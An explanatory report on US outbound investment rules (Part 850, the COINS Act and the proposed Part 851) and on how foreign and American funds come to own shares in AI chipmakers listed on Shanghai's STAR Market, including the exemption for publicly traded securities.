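# US outbound investment rules and foreign capital in AI chipmakers on Shanghai's STAR Market

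## How foreign investors come to own Shanghai-listed AI chip stocks

The United States restricts investment by its citizens and companies in Chinese semiconductor and artificial intelligence (AI) firms. Since 2 January 2025, the Treasury Department has run these restrictions as the Outbound Investment Security Program, which bans some investments and requires Americans to report others. Americans can still own small stakes in Chinese AI chipmakers through index funds, often without knowing it. Several of these chipmakers trade on the Shanghai Stock Exchange, and a fund that copies an index of Chinese shares buys the shares in that index, whatever its managers think of the companies. Caixin's *MSCI Fast-Tracks Chinese Chipmaker CXMT Into Indexes After Mega IPO* (2026) reports that the index company MSCI scheduled CXMT, a newly listed memory-chip maker, to join its China All Shares Index on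 10 August 2026. This gave funds that track the index a reason to buy CXMT.

### The STAR Market and its chipmakers

CXMT trades on the STAR Market, a board that the Shanghai Stock Exchange opened in 2019 for science and technology companies. At the end of July 2026, the board had 612 companies with a combined value of 15.77 trillion yuan, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). Their shares are A-shares, meaning shares of mainland companies that trade in yuan in Shanghai, Shenzhen or Beijing. The board admits companies that are not yet profitable, which suits chip designers with large research costs.

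The two largest AI chip designers on the STAR Market are Cambricon and Hygon. Cambricon, based in Beijing, went public in 2020. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 9.5 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom* (2026). Hygon makes general-purpose processors as well as AI accelerators. On 27 October 2026, Cambricon had a market value of 574.1 billion yuan and Hygon 434.7 billion. Both were more than 40% below their highs of around July, according to Ge's *Chart of the Day* (2026).

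Moore Threads and MetaX are younger and smaller. Both were founded in 2020, design graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI computing), and joined the STAR Market in December 2025. Moore Threads had revenue of 1.74 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026), while MetaX had 1.32 billion. SMIC, also on the STAR Market, is instead China's largest foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs.

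### New shares, existing shares and funds

A chipmaker receives money when investors buy new shares from it in the primary market, but not when they trade existing shares with each other in the secondary market. MetaX raised about 4.2 billion yuan in the primary market in December 2025 by selling 40.1 million new shares at 104.66 yuan each, according to 环球网, a Chinese news site. Moore Threads sold its new shares at 114.28 yuan, and on the first day of trading, 5 December 2025, the price closed 425% higher, at roughly 600 yuan. Someone who bought at that close paid another investor, so Moore Threads still received only 114.28 yuan per share.

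Secondary trading can still affect a company's finances, because a company with a high share price can pay for things with new shares. SMIC did this in June 2026, when it issued 547 million shares, worth 40.6 billion yuan, to buy out the other owners of a manufacturing subsidiary in Beijing, as Cao (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post. The effect is indirect, and its size is hard to measure.

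Most small savers own these shares through a fund. An index fund holds the shares in a published index, in roughly the index's proportions, and its managers do not pick companies. An exchange-traded fund (ETF) is a fund whose units trade on a stock exchange throughout the day, and most ETFs follow an index. A saver who buys an existing ETF unit from another saver sends no money to China. But when demand for units exceeds supply, the fund creates new ones and buys more of the underlying shares, normally in the secondary market.

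### Northbound Stock Connect

Foreign funds buy Shanghai-listed shares mainly through Stock Connect, a link between the Hong Kong and mainland exchanges that started in November 2014. Its northbound side lets investors outside the mainland trade eligible mainland shares through a Hong Kong broker. Average daily northbound turnover reached 324.1 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, up 70% on a year earlier, according to *The Stock Connect problem* (Yiu, 2026).

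STAR shares joined the Hong Kong–Shanghai trading link in February 2021. IR Impact's *New way for overseas investors to access China's Star Market* explains that foreign institutions previously needed a separate mainland licence to trade them. Only 12 STAR companies qualified for northbound trading at first, including AMEC, which makes chip-etching equipment. HKEX, which runs the Hong Kong exchange, restricted STAR trading to "institutional professional investors" from the start. These include banks, brokers, insurers, pension schemes and investment funds. A private individual with a Hong Kong brokerage account can therefore buy Shanghai main-board shares northbound, but not STAR shares such as Cambricon.

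Eligibility used to depend on membership of two narrower Shanghai indexes. In March 2023 the exchanges widened the test, and the number of northbound stocks across Shanghai and Shenzhen rose by 1,034 to 2,528, Global Times reported. Under the current rules of the Shanghai Stock Exchange, a share qualifies if it belongs to the broad SSE A-share Index and passes three tests over the previous six months:

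- an average market value of at least 5 billion yuan
- average daily turnover of at least 30 million yuan
- suspension from trading on fewer than half of the trading days

Companies with unequal voting rights face further conditions. A company that also has shares in Hong Kong can qualify by that fact instead.

Stock Connect carries orders only for shares that already trade. It has no "IPO connect", in Yiu's phrase, that would let a Hong Kong investor apply for shares in a mainland IPO. Investors who relied on the link therefore could not subscribe when Moore Threads and MetaX went public. They had to wait for the shares to start trading, and then for the exchanges to add them to the eligible list.

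It is less clear when that second wait ended, but the six-month tests point to the summer of 2026. By then both companies had traded for about half a year and were far above the minimum size. HKEX added five Shanghai shares on 24 February 2026 and 113 more on 22 June, according to two circulars, both titled *Changes of SSE-Listed China Connect Securities List* (2026). Both GPU makers were more likely added in June, but the circulars don't confirm this because they give only the number of additions, not the names.

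### The qualified foreign investor scheme

The older route is the qualified foreign investor scheme, which market participants still call QFII. A foreign institution applies to China's securities regulator for a licence, opens an account with a mainland custodian bank and trades directly on the mainland. Typical users are asset managers, banks, insurers and sovereign wealth funds. A licence holder can buy any STAR share from the day it starts trading, with no six-month test.

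A qualified foreign investor can also take part in the flotation itself, which is the biggest difference between this scheme and Stock Connect. Part of a STAR offering goes to institutions that bid for it. In the Moore Threads offering, the favoured class of bidder received 98.44% of this portion, according to 金融界's *摩尔线程解禁日复盘* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial portal. That class includes mutual funds, pension and social security funds, insurers and qualified foreign investors. The percentage covers the whole class, so we can't tell from it whether any foreigner received shares. But a licensed foreign institution could have bought new Moore Threads shares and so put money directly into the company. The American rules treat that very differently from buying the same shares on the exchange a week later.

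Foreign investors face the same ownership caps under both schemes. One foreign investor may hold at most 10% of a listed company's shares, and all foreign investors together may hold at most 30% as A-shares. The exchanges combine holdings under both schemes to apply the 30% cap. They stop northbound purchases of a company's shares once the foreign total reaches 28%, and allow them again when it falls below 26%.

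### Funds, and a possible third road

An American index fund buys the shares through one of these two routes. A saver in Ohio who owns units of the fund does not meet Hong Kong's definition of an institutional professional investor and has no Chinese licence, but the fund or its manager qualifies. Chinese rules apply only to the fund, which owns the shares.

Foreigners can also buy some mainland ETFs through northbound Stock Connect trading. Stocks eligible for northbound trading must make up at least 60%, by weight, of the index such an ETF tracks. The rest can be ineligible, so a foreigner could in principle own a little of a newly listed chipmaker through a mainland ETF before Stock Connect admits the chipmaker's shares.

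Hong Kong listings would give foreign investors another way to buy into these companies. Caixin's *Moore Threads Plans Hong Kong Listing to Fuel AI Chip Push* (2026) reports that Moore Threads announced on 9 August 2026 that it plans to issue shares there, subject to its shareholders' approval. MetaX's shareholders have already approved a similar plan, and the company's half-year report, 沐曦股份's *2026年半年度报告* (2026), describes the work as under way. Foreigners could subscribe to those offerings without a mainland licence. A Hong Kong listing would also make the companies' Shanghai shares eligible for northbound trading, if they are not already.

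### How much foreigners hold

Foreign holdings of A-shares by all routes reached a record of more than 4 trillion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *Foreign investors' holdings of Chinese A-shares* (2026). Most of this was northbound holdings through Stock Connect, which stood at 3.13 trillion yuan at the end of June, according to data from Choice reported by Wu (2026) in the South China Morning Post. The two totals come from different compilers, so the gap between them only roughly indicates what foreigners hold outside Stock Connect.

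The three largest northbound positions were CATL (batteries), Zhongji Innolight (optical modules for data centres) and Naura (chip-manufacturing equipment). None of them designs AI chips or trades on the STAR Market, so these trillions should not be read as money in AI chips.

Foreigners can build large stakes in STAR companies, though. Northbound investors held more than 13% of AMEC, one of the first 12 STAR companies eligible for northbound trading, at the end of June 2026, according to the Korean news service article *해외자금 A주 베팅 역대 최고② '첨단기술주'로 재편된 투자지형도* (배, 2026). Across both mainland exchanges, they held more than 10% of each of 23 companies.

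The newer GPU makers are very different. Northbound investors' shares are registered in the name of a single nominee, the Hong Kong Securities Clearing Company, so a sizeable combined stake appears as one entry in a company's list of large shareholders. 沐曦股份's *2026年半年度报告摘要* (2026) lists MetaX's ten largest shareholders on 30 June 2026, and the nominee is not among them. The tenth holder had 1.76%, so northbound investors together had at most that much.

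The upper limit on northbound holdings is even lower for Moore Threads. Its largest holder of freely tradable shares on the same date was a mainland mutual fund with 1,250,276 shares, according to 中金在线's *摩尔线程跌3.31% 二季度末永赢基金为最大流通股东* (2026). The northbound total therefore cannot have been larger than that, or less than 0.27% of the company's 470 million shares. At the mid-September price of 346 yuan, that stake would be worth about 430 million yuan.

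These June ceilings are a poor guide to what foreigners will hold a year later. If the two companies became eligible on 22 June, foreigners had little more than a week to buy before the count. Moore Threads also had only 30.2 million tradable shares before 7 September 2026, about 6% of the total, because founders, early backers and many of the institutions in the offering had agreed not to sell for a time. When one such lock-up expired, the figure rose to about 56 million, or 11.9%, and a further 186 million shares are due for release on 7 December, according to 郑 (2026) in *百亿账面解禁压顶！摩尔线程、沐曦先后迎来限售股大考*.

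The evidence on Cambricon and Hygon is mostly about trading, and it doesn't give the percentage of either company that foreigners own. Cambricon was the second most traded Shanghai stock northbound on 22 June 2026, with turnover of 3.77 billion yuan, according to 东方财富网's *6月22日北向资金最新动向（附十大成交股）* (2026). Foreigners can therefore trade it and do so heavily, but turnover adds purchases and sales together, so it doesn't show how many shares they hold. The best figure for Hygon is for mainland mutual funds, which bought 23.39 billion yuan more of its shares than they sold in the first half of 2026, the most for any stock, according to fund disclosures reported by 张 and 万 (2026) in *公募上半年调仓路径明晰*.

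Domestic owners dominate the available shareholder lists. MetaX's founder, Chen Weiliang, and two partnerships that Chen manages held 20.6% of the company in June 2026. A state-owned restructuring fund held 1.76%, and a national AI investment fund was among the strategic investors in MetaX's IPO. Moore Threads' largest holders are mainland partnerships, the biggest of which owns 12.38%, according to Investing.com's undated ownership page, *Moore Threads Technology Co Ltd (688795)*. The same page lists mutual funds and ETFs, both Chinese and foreign, at a combined 1.09%. At SMIC, the Big Fund, a state-backed chip investment fund, became the third-largest shareholder through the June 2026 deal.

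### Foreign does not mean American

Even a perfect northbound figure would not show how much Americans own, which is what Washington most wants to know. The nominee holds shares for American pension funds, London hedge funds and Singaporean insurers alike, and the published totals do not separate them. The "overseas" label can also be loose. The only "overseas natural person" on MetaX's shareholder list, Ge Weidong, held 3.58%, but Ge also controls a Shanghai investment company that held another 3.15%, which the list classes as domestic. All of Ge's personal stake was still under lock-up, so it did not come from ordinary trading on the exchange and would not appear in northbound data.

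Investors' nationality is easier to identify from data collected in their home countries. South Korea's securities depository publishes what Koreans buy abroad, including net purchases of nearly $20 million of Cambricon in about a month to early June 2026, according to 东方财富网's *韩国投资者涌入A股科技股，寒武纪单月吸金近1.3亿元* (2026). For the United States, the nearest equivalent is the list of holdings that registered funds file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Adding up those filings would give a usable minimum for American fund money in each chipmaker. The total would omit hedge funds and Americans who invest through funds based abroad, and it would count American funds' foreign customers as American.

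## Which investments the US program bans or requires to be reported

The program began with Executive Order 14105, which President Joe Biden signed on 9 August 2023. The order declared a national emergency over the advance of sensitive technology in China and directed the US Treasury to write rules for American investment in semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. Treasury published the final rule on 15 November 2024 under the title *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), and it took effect on 2 January 2025. Lawyers call it Part 850, after its place in the Code of Federal Regulations.

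Treasury said it was worried that American investors give companies management help, contacts, standing and access to further finance, as well as money. Part 850 therefore focuses on deals such as venture capital rounds, which provide both the money and this support.

For its first year, the program was based only on the executive order, which a later president could have revoked. Congress wrote the program into law on 18 December 2025 by enacting the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act). The Act requires Treasury to write new regulations, and Part 850 stays in force until it does, according to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026).

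### Who must comply, and for which companies

Treasury does not review deals case by case or publish a list of covered companies. U.S. Treasury's *Additional Information on Final Regulations Implementing Outbound Investment Executive Order (E.O. 14105)* (2024) leaves that work to the investor, who has to settle five points:

1. Is the investor a US person, or does a US person control it?
2. Is the target a "covered foreign person"?
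3. Is the deal a "covered transaction"?
4. Did the investor know the relevant facts, or have reason to know them?
5. Does Part 850 ban the deal, or only require a report?

US persons are American citizens and permanent residents, entities organised under US law (with their foreign branches), and anyone in the United States. A US person controls a foreign company if it holds more than half of the company's votes or of its board's voting power. It controls a foreign fund if it is the fund's general partner or investment adviser, so a Cayman Islands fund with an adviser in New York counts as controlled even if all its money comes from the Gulf. The controlling US person must report the foreign entity's notifiable deals and take all reasonable steps to prevent its prohibited ones.

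Americans who work for foreign investors have a narrower duty. An American executive at a Singaporean fund may not "knowingly direct" a deal that Part 850 would prohibit if an American investor made it. The executive can comply by staying out of the deal's approval, documents and negotiations.

The target is a covered foreign person if it is Chinese and engages in an activity on Part 850's list. Companies from Hong Kong and Macau count as Chinese. So does a company registered elsewhere if its headquarters or principal place of business is in China, or if Chinese persons own at least 50% of it.

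A holding company outside China that owns a stake in a Shanghai chip designer is also a covered foreign person if the designer accounts for more than half of any one of its revenue, net income, capital spending or operating costs. For example, a holding company that gets 40% of its revenue from the designer is still covered if 55% of its capital spending goes through the designer.

### Which deals count, and what the investor must know

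Part 850 covers six kinds of deal:

- buying equity, or a right to acquire equity
- lending on terms that resemble equity, such as a share of profits or a board seat
- converting a convertible interest into equity
- setting up or expanding operations in China that will carry out a listed activity
- forming a joint venture with a Chinese partner to carry out a listed activity
- becoming a limited partner (a passive investor) in a foreign fund that will probably invest in Chinese companies in these sectors, if the fund then makes a covered investment

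The program can cover a convertible note twice, when the investor buys it and again when it converts. Ordinary loans, technology licences and procurement contracts fall outside the program unless someone uses them to evade it.

The most important exception for the STAR Market covers listed securities and registered funds, so an American can buy Cambricon's shares on the exchange. Other exceptions cover limited-partner stakes of up to $2 million, buyouts of all the Chinese owners, commitments that were binding before 2 January 2025, and shares that employees receive as pay. Treasury can also exempt a single deal in the national interest.

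An investor "knows" a fact if the investor is aware of it, is aware that it is highly probable, or has reason to know it. Treasury judges this by what a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" would have found, and considers the questions the investor asked, the contractual assurances it sought and any evasive answers it ignored. Because there is no published list of covered companies, much of the work of complying with the program is making this inquiry.

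### The line between a ban and a report

Part 850 prohibits a deal or requires it to be reported based on what the target company does, regardless of what the money is for. If a company designs one chip above the performance threshold and ten below it, the rule bans the investment even if the contract reserves the money for the slower chips.

Every Chinese chip designer is at least on the notifiable side, because Part 850 requires a report for the design, fabrication or packaging of any integrated circuit that it does not place under the ban. This includes a company that designs controllers for washing machines. The ban covers the more advanced work:

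- **Design:** chips that meet the performance test described below, and software for designing chips.
- **Manufacturing:** logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors; DRAM memory at 18 nanometres or below; and NAND flash memory with at least 128 layers.
- **Packaging:** advanced techniques that stack chips or place them side by side on a shared base.
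- **Equipment:** front-end tools for volume chip production, and tools for volume advanced packaging.

The manufacturing limits matter for a foundry such as SMIC or a memory maker such as CXMT, and the equipment ban matters for a toolmaker such as AMEC. AI chip designers generally have other companies make their chips, so the design test matters most for them. But Part 850 also bans investment in companies that develop, install or sell supercomputers above a stated size, and this could cover a designer that sells whole computing clusters.

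### The performance test for AI chips

Part 850 does not contain a performance figure for chip design. It cites entry 3A090.a of the Commerce Department's export controls, which lists chips that need a licence for export to China. Commerce simplified that entry in October 2023, in a rule published in the Federal Register (2023). Since then a chip has met the test in either of two ways:

- a total processing performance of at least 4,800
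- a total processing performance of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92

Total processing performance is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 300 × 16 = 4,800, exactly the threshold. If the same chip does 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second, it also scores 4,800. If a chip's scores differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts.

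Performance density is that score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only silicon with non-planar transistors. The density test stops a designer from escaping the controls by splitting one large processor into several small ones. These invented chips show how the two tests combine:

| 16-bit operations per second | Area | Total processing performance | Performance density | Investment in the designer |
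|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 trillion | 600 mm² | 4,800 | 8.0 | Prohibited |
| 120 trillion | 300 mm² | 1,920 | 6.4 | Prohibited |
| 120 trillion | 400 mm² | 1,920 | 4.8 | Notifiable |
| 90 trillion | 200 mm² | 1,440 | 7.2 | Notifiable |

The second and third chips are equally fast, and the third falls below the threshold only because its area is larger. Export controls also cover some slower chips under entry 3A090.b, but Part 850 cites only 3A090.a. An American can therefore invest in a designer whose chips meet only the 3A090.b test, provided the investor reports the deal.

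Part 850 cites the entry rather than copying its numbers, so a change by Commerce would presumably also change which investments are covered. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security amended its chip controls again in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule's summary describes new controls on overseas data centres, diversion through third countries and chip manufacturing, but mentions no new performance threshold.

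### How the Entity List changes the answer

Investment in a company on the Entity List is prohibited if the company carries out any activity that Part 850 covers, even one that would otherwise only have to be reported. The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive specified US goods or technology. Several other lists have the same effect, including the NS-CMIC List, Treasury's list of Chinese companies whose publicly traded securities Americans may not buy.

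Commerce added Hygon to the Entity List in June 2019, SMIC in December 2020, Cambricon in December 2022 and Moore Threads in October 2023. Private American investment in any of the four is prohibited while that company remains on the list, however slow its chips are. MetaX was not added in any of those rounds, so an investor would have to apply the performance test to its chips. Commerce revises the list often, and the prohibition depends on the company's status on the day of the deal.

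However, being on the Entity List does not by itself bring a company into the program. Part 850 does not restrict investment in an Entity List company that only makes furniture, for example, because making furniture is not a covered activity. Being on the list also does not override the exception for shares that trade on an exchange.

### A private funding round

For example, a California venture capital firm might want to pay $20 million for new shares in an unlisted AI chip designer in Shanghai. The firm is a US person, and the designer is a covered foreign person because it is Chinese and designs integrated circuits. Buying its shares is a covered transaction, and no exception applies. The firm could not plausibly claim that it didn't know what the designer does, since it is investing because of the designer's chips.

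If the designer's fastest chip is the first one in the table, the firm cannot invest. If it is the third, and the designer is on none of the lists, the firm can invest without Treasury's permission but must report the deal within 30 days of completing it. The report covers the commercial reasons for the deal, the designer's officers and owners, its known customers and the manufacturing technology behind its chips. The firm must keep its supporting documents for ten years.

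If the firm learns after closing that the designer was already working on a faster chip, it has 30 days to tell Treasury, even if the deal would have been prohibited. Reporting does not protect the firm if Treasury concludes that a diligent investor would have found out earlier.

### Notifications and penalties

Treasury received about 100 notifications in roughly the first 21 months of the program, according to its proposal for the new rules, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). The notifications came from venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks and individuals. When it wrote Part 850, Treasury expected 180 investors to file about 318 notifications a year. The actual rate is about 57 a year, less than a fifth of the forecast.

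Notifications may have fallen short of Treasury's forecast because investors dropped deals they could legally have made, because they failed to report deals they made, or because the forecast was too high. Treasury has been monitoring investments that were unreported or potentially prohibited, so it evidently suspects some non-compliance. The notifications also can't show how many prohibited deals the program prevented, because an investor who drops a deal has nothing to report.

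The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the deal or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. The fixed sum was $368,136 when Treasury issued the rule and rises with inflation. For the $20 million funding round, the maximum would be $40 million. Treasury can also force an investor to sell what it bought in a prohibited deal. A wilful violation is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

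Treasury fined a US company $200,000 in July 2026 for not reporting its subsidiary's $92,500 investment in a Chinese AI and robotics company, according to an automated news summary, AiSeek's *U.S. Treasury proposes expanding high-tech investment restrictions on China* (2026). The details of this second-hand account need some caution, but the sums are consistent with the rules. The fine exceeds $185,000, which is twice the investment, so it would have to rely on the higher fixed limit. If the account is right, Treasury is willing to pursue small deals and to fine an investor more than the amount invested.

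### What the proposed Part 851 would change

On 22 October 2026 Treasury proposed Part 851, which would replace Part 850. Some of the changes were required by the COINS Act, which added Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia to the countries of concern, and supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the covered technologies. Treasury used its power under the Act to add biotechnology. Wiseman and Tang (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, that the new rules would apply only to investments above $50,000. The rules would still exclude stock purchases.

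The biggest change for AI is a flat ban. Part 850 bans investment in developers of AI systems for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, and in developers of any system trained with more than 10^25 operations. It requires a report for systems trained with more than 10^23, and for some uses such as controlling robots. Part 851 would drop these tiers and ban investment in a covered foreign person that develops any AI system, as WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) explains. (The proposal calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term.)

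Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) attributes the change to AI progressing too fast for any single computing threshold to keep up. For example, a thousand of the chips described earlier, each running at 40% of its peak of 300 trillion operations a second, would pass 10^23 operations in about ten days. Ten thousand of them would pass 10^25 in a little over three months.

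The flat ban could also apply to chip designers. Under Part 850, an investment in a designer that makes slow chips and is not on a list must be reported, even if the designer also trains a small language model to demonstrate its hardware. Under Part 851, training that model would seem to make investment in the whole company prohibited.

For chips themselves, the proposal keeps both tiers but widens them:

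| | Part 850, in force | Part 851, proposed |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Ban or report, depending on use and training compute | Ban for any AI system |
| Chips and components under the ban | Advanced design, manufacturing and packaging | Also high-bandwidth memory, radiation-hardened chips, photonic chips and optical components |
| Other chips | Report for design, fabrication and packaging | Report for all development and production, including testing and assembly |
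| Lists that turn a report into a ban | Entity List, NS-CMIC List and others | Also the 1260H List and a forthcoming biotechnology list |
| US executives at foreign companies | Must not direct prohibited deals | Must also report notifiable deals that they direct |

High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, and optical components carry data between the machines in a data centre. Large AI systems need both, and the ban would extend beyond processors to cover them. The requirement to report investments in ordinary chipmakers is less of a change, because Part 850 already covers anyone who designs, makes or packages a chip. Rhodium Group also lists equipment for older manufacturing processes as notifiable. If that includes front-end tools, the proposal would be looser here than Part 850, which bans investment in makers of any such tools for volume production.

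The 1260H List is the Pentagon's list of firms it considers Chinese military companies operating in the United States. Under the proposal, a notifiable deal would become prohibited if the target or any of its affiliates or subsidiaries were on the list. An investor in a small chip designer would therefore have to check the designer's affiliates and subsidiaries as well as the designer itself.

Part 851 would also count a company as Chinese if a Chinese person can direct its management, by contract or otherwise. Rhodium Group connects the broader definitions to Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that moved to Singapore. Treasury had struggled to justify its review of the American firm Benchmark's investment in Manus.

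The new duty on executives comes from the COINS Act, which Sidley (2026) reads as requiring Americans to notify Treasury when they direct a foreign company's notifiable deal. Today, the American at the Singaporean fund only has to stay out of prohibited deals. Under that reading, the American would also have to report the fund's purchase of a stake in a designer of slow chips, or stay out of the decision.

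Lawyers and analysts disagree about how large a change this is. The law firm Wiley, in *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), describes "modest changes" to the technologies and countries covered, while Rhodium Group calls the prohibitions "uncharacteristically broad". The change is modest for Cambricon or Moore Threads, because private investment in them is already banned as a result of their place on the Entity List. It is much larger for a young AI company with a small model, where an American investor may now have no duty but would be barred from investing in future.

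Treasury is taking comments until 7 December 2026, and the COINS Act requires a final rule by 13 March 2027. The proposal is not retroactive, so a funding round that closes before the new rules take effect will remain under Part 850.

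## Why listed shares and funds are exempt, and where the exemption ends

The outbound program bans private American investment in Cambricon, but it sets no limit on how many of the company's shares an American fund can buy on the Shanghai exchange, because it has an exception for publicly traded securities.

### What the exception covers

Part 850's text, which WilmerHale (2024) published in a comparison with Treasury's earlier draft, exempts two kinds of purchase that matter for the STAR Market:

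- **Listed securities:** any security that trades on an exchange or "over the counter" (through dealers instead of an exchange), in any country and any currency.
- **Registered funds:** any security issued by an investment company registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, such as an index fund, mutual fund or ETF.

A share that trades only in Shanghai therefore qualifies just as a New York share would.

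The exemption for registered funds covers investors who buy units of a fund, but not the fund's own purchases. An American fund is a US person, so it needs an exemption for whatever it buys. Its purchases of Cambricon shares on the exchange are exempt, but buying a stake in an unlisted chip designer is not. Funds registered only abroad don't qualify as registered funds, but an American can buy units of a Hong Kong ETF as listed securities if they trade on an exchange.

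Both exemptions apply only if the investor gains no rights in the Chinese company beyond "standard minority shareholder protections", the usual safeguards against abuse by a majority owner. Part 850's examples include the power to block a sale of nearly all the company's assets or contracts with its majority investors, and the right to buy enough new shares to avoid dilution. A right to appoint a director goes further, so even a 0.5% stake cannot qualify if it comes with a guaranteed board seat. A 3% stake with ordinary voting rights can qualify, because the condition limits the investor's rights and not the size of the stake.

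### Treasury's reasons

The U.S. Treasury said in its final rule that it had focused on investments likely to convey "both capital and intangible benefits". Active investors bring intangible benefits such as advice and contacts. An index fund that buys 0.1% of a chipmaker from another shareholder brings almost none of these benefits, and its money goes to the seller, not the chipmaker.

Treasury also wanted to limit unintended consequences. Several commenters on its draft asked it to preserve an open investment policy, but one supported denying companies that pose a threat any access to American investors or capital markets.

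Treasury's reasoning fits trades between investors better than it fits a listed company's sale of new shares, because the company receives the money from that sale even if the buyer offers no advice. Treasury made clear in December 2025 that the exception still covers many of these sales.

### What the December 2025 guidance settled

During the program's first year, investment banks and their lawyers complained that the exception's wording left it unclear whether it covered routine public offerings, according to *Updated FAQs on Publicly Traded Securities Exception to Outbound Investment Rule* (2026), a post on a site for corporate lawyers. Treasury published seven new FAQ answers on 23 December 2025 (McDermott Will & Schulte, *New guidance on OISP’s publicly traded securities exception and the COINS Act*, 2026). Most widened the exception or confirmed a broad reading of it.

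**Subscriptions before a listing.** An investor can agree to buy shares before a company lists and still use the exception, provided the purchase settles, meaning the shares change hands, after they have listed, according to Sidley's *Treasury Clarifies Outbound Investment Regulations with New FAQs on Publicly Traded Securities* (2026).

A follow-on offering is a sale of new shares by a company that is already listed. The new shares are exempt if they belong to the same class as the traded ones and are "fungible" with them when issued. Treasury cites a shared identification number and identical material rights, such as votes and dividends, as examples of what makes shares fungible. An American can therefore fund a listed chipmaker directly, even one on the Entity List, by buying new shares that meet these conditions.

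A bank that helps arrange an offering without acquiring shares is not making a covered investment. If the bank underwrites the offering by promising to buy shares that nobody else takes, it can use the exception as long as it receives them after the listing. A bank that receives shares before trading starts may be making a covered investment, according to Debevoise's *The Outbound Investment Rule* (2026).

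**Contingent interests** are rights to acquire shares later, such as a convertible note. The exception now covers a note that converts only into listed shares, even if the note itself does not trade. The investor still has to check the conversion separately. Debevoise infers that an option to buy listed shares may qualify for the same reason.

Treasury reversed its position on whether the right to nominate a director could end the exemption. In 2024 it had said that this right went beyond standard protections. Chinese law can give the right to a shareholder with as little as 1% of a listed company, so a large fund could have lost the exemption because of a right it received automatically and never meant to use. A 1% stake in Cambricon was worth about 5.7 billion yuan at the company's market value in late October 2026, so this was a problem for big institutions rather than small savers.

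Treasury now accepts a right to nominate a director if similar shareholders generally have it simply because of their minority holdings. An investor with a right to appoint a director still loses the exception, even if every similar shareholder has that right. The two rights differ because other shareholders can vote down a nominee.

### Cases at the boundary

The table applies these rules to an American investor. "Exempt" means that the outbound program requires neither permission nor a report.

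| Purchase | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A unit of a US-registered ETF that holds Cambricon | Exempt | The fund is registered |
| Cambricon shares on the Shanghai exchange | Exempt | The shares already trade |
| New shares in a STAR flotation, delivered before trading starts | Not exempt | The shares do not yet trade |
| Cambricon shares, with a right to appoint a director | Prohibited | The right exceeds standard protections, and Cambricon is on the Entity List |
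| New shares in a private placement by a listed chipmaker, with a lock-up | Unclear | The shares carry ordinary rights, but the buyer cannot sell them at first |
| A $3 million limited-partner stake in a foreign fund that buys chipmakers before they list | Exempt only with a contractual assurance | The stake exceeds $2 million |

On the mainland, the clearing house normally registers new shares in investors' names before the first day of trading, so the guidance on subscriptions does little to help an American institution that subscribes to a STAR flotation. If a licensed American institution had received Moore Threads shares in the December 2025 offering, it would have made a prohibited investment, because the company was already on the Entity List. It could have bought the shares legally on the first day of trading. MetaX was not on the list, so subscribing to its shares would have been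 either prohibited or notifiable, depending on the performance of its chips.

Moore Threads and MetaX, which already have shares listed in Shanghai, also plan to offer shares in Hong Kong. The new shares would probably fail Treasury's test of fungibility, even though the sales resemble follow-on offerings, because Hong Kong shares have a different identification number from a company's Shanghai shares and investors can't swap one for the other. The exemption would then depend on whether American buyers received their shares before or after trading opened in Hong Kong, so the banks arranging the sale would have reason to schedule delivery carefully.

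In a private placement, a listed company sells new shares to a small group of chosen investors, as Cambricon did in 2025. Chinese rules bar the buyers from selling for at least six months, and it is unclear whether shares under such a lock-up are fungible with those traded on the exchange.

The case for exempting locked-up shares is that they belong to the same class as freely traded shares and carry the same votes and dividends, which are the rights Treasury gave as examples. The lock-up also ends without anyone having to exchange the shares. The case against is that Treasury requires the shares to be fungible "upon issuance", and on that day a share its owner cannot sell is not interchangeable with one that trades freely. The program's purpose also favours the stricter reading, since the company receives the money and deals directly with a few large investors, who may be better placed than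 an index fund to offer it contacts and advice.

An investor would take a serious risk by relying on the more generous reading. If that reading is wrong and the company is on the Entity List, the investment would be prohibited. The COINS Act directs Treasury to set up a procedure for advisory opinions, which would suit this question, although Skadden expects it to be narrow and limited.

The program covers a limited partner's stake in a private fund only if the fund is not a US person, as Reed Smith's *Outbound investment rules expanded* explains. If the fund is a US person, the fund itself must comply.

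A $3 million commitment to a foreign fund that buys unlisted chipmakers is over the $2 million limit. The investor can't avoid the limit by putting $1.5 million into the main fund and $1.5 million into a linked co-investment vehicle, because the two are added together under Part 850. However, the limit does not apply if the investor obtains a binding contractual assurance that the fund will not use the investor's capital for prohibited or notifiable deals.

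Without the assurance, the investor's stake becomes a covered transaction when the fund buys into a chipmaker, and whether it is prohibited or notifiable depends on the chipmaker. This is true even if the chipmaker later lists, because the fund bought the shares before they traded. The stake isn't covered if the fund only buys shares on the Shanghai exchange, since an American could buy the same shares directly.

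### The list that does ban listed shares

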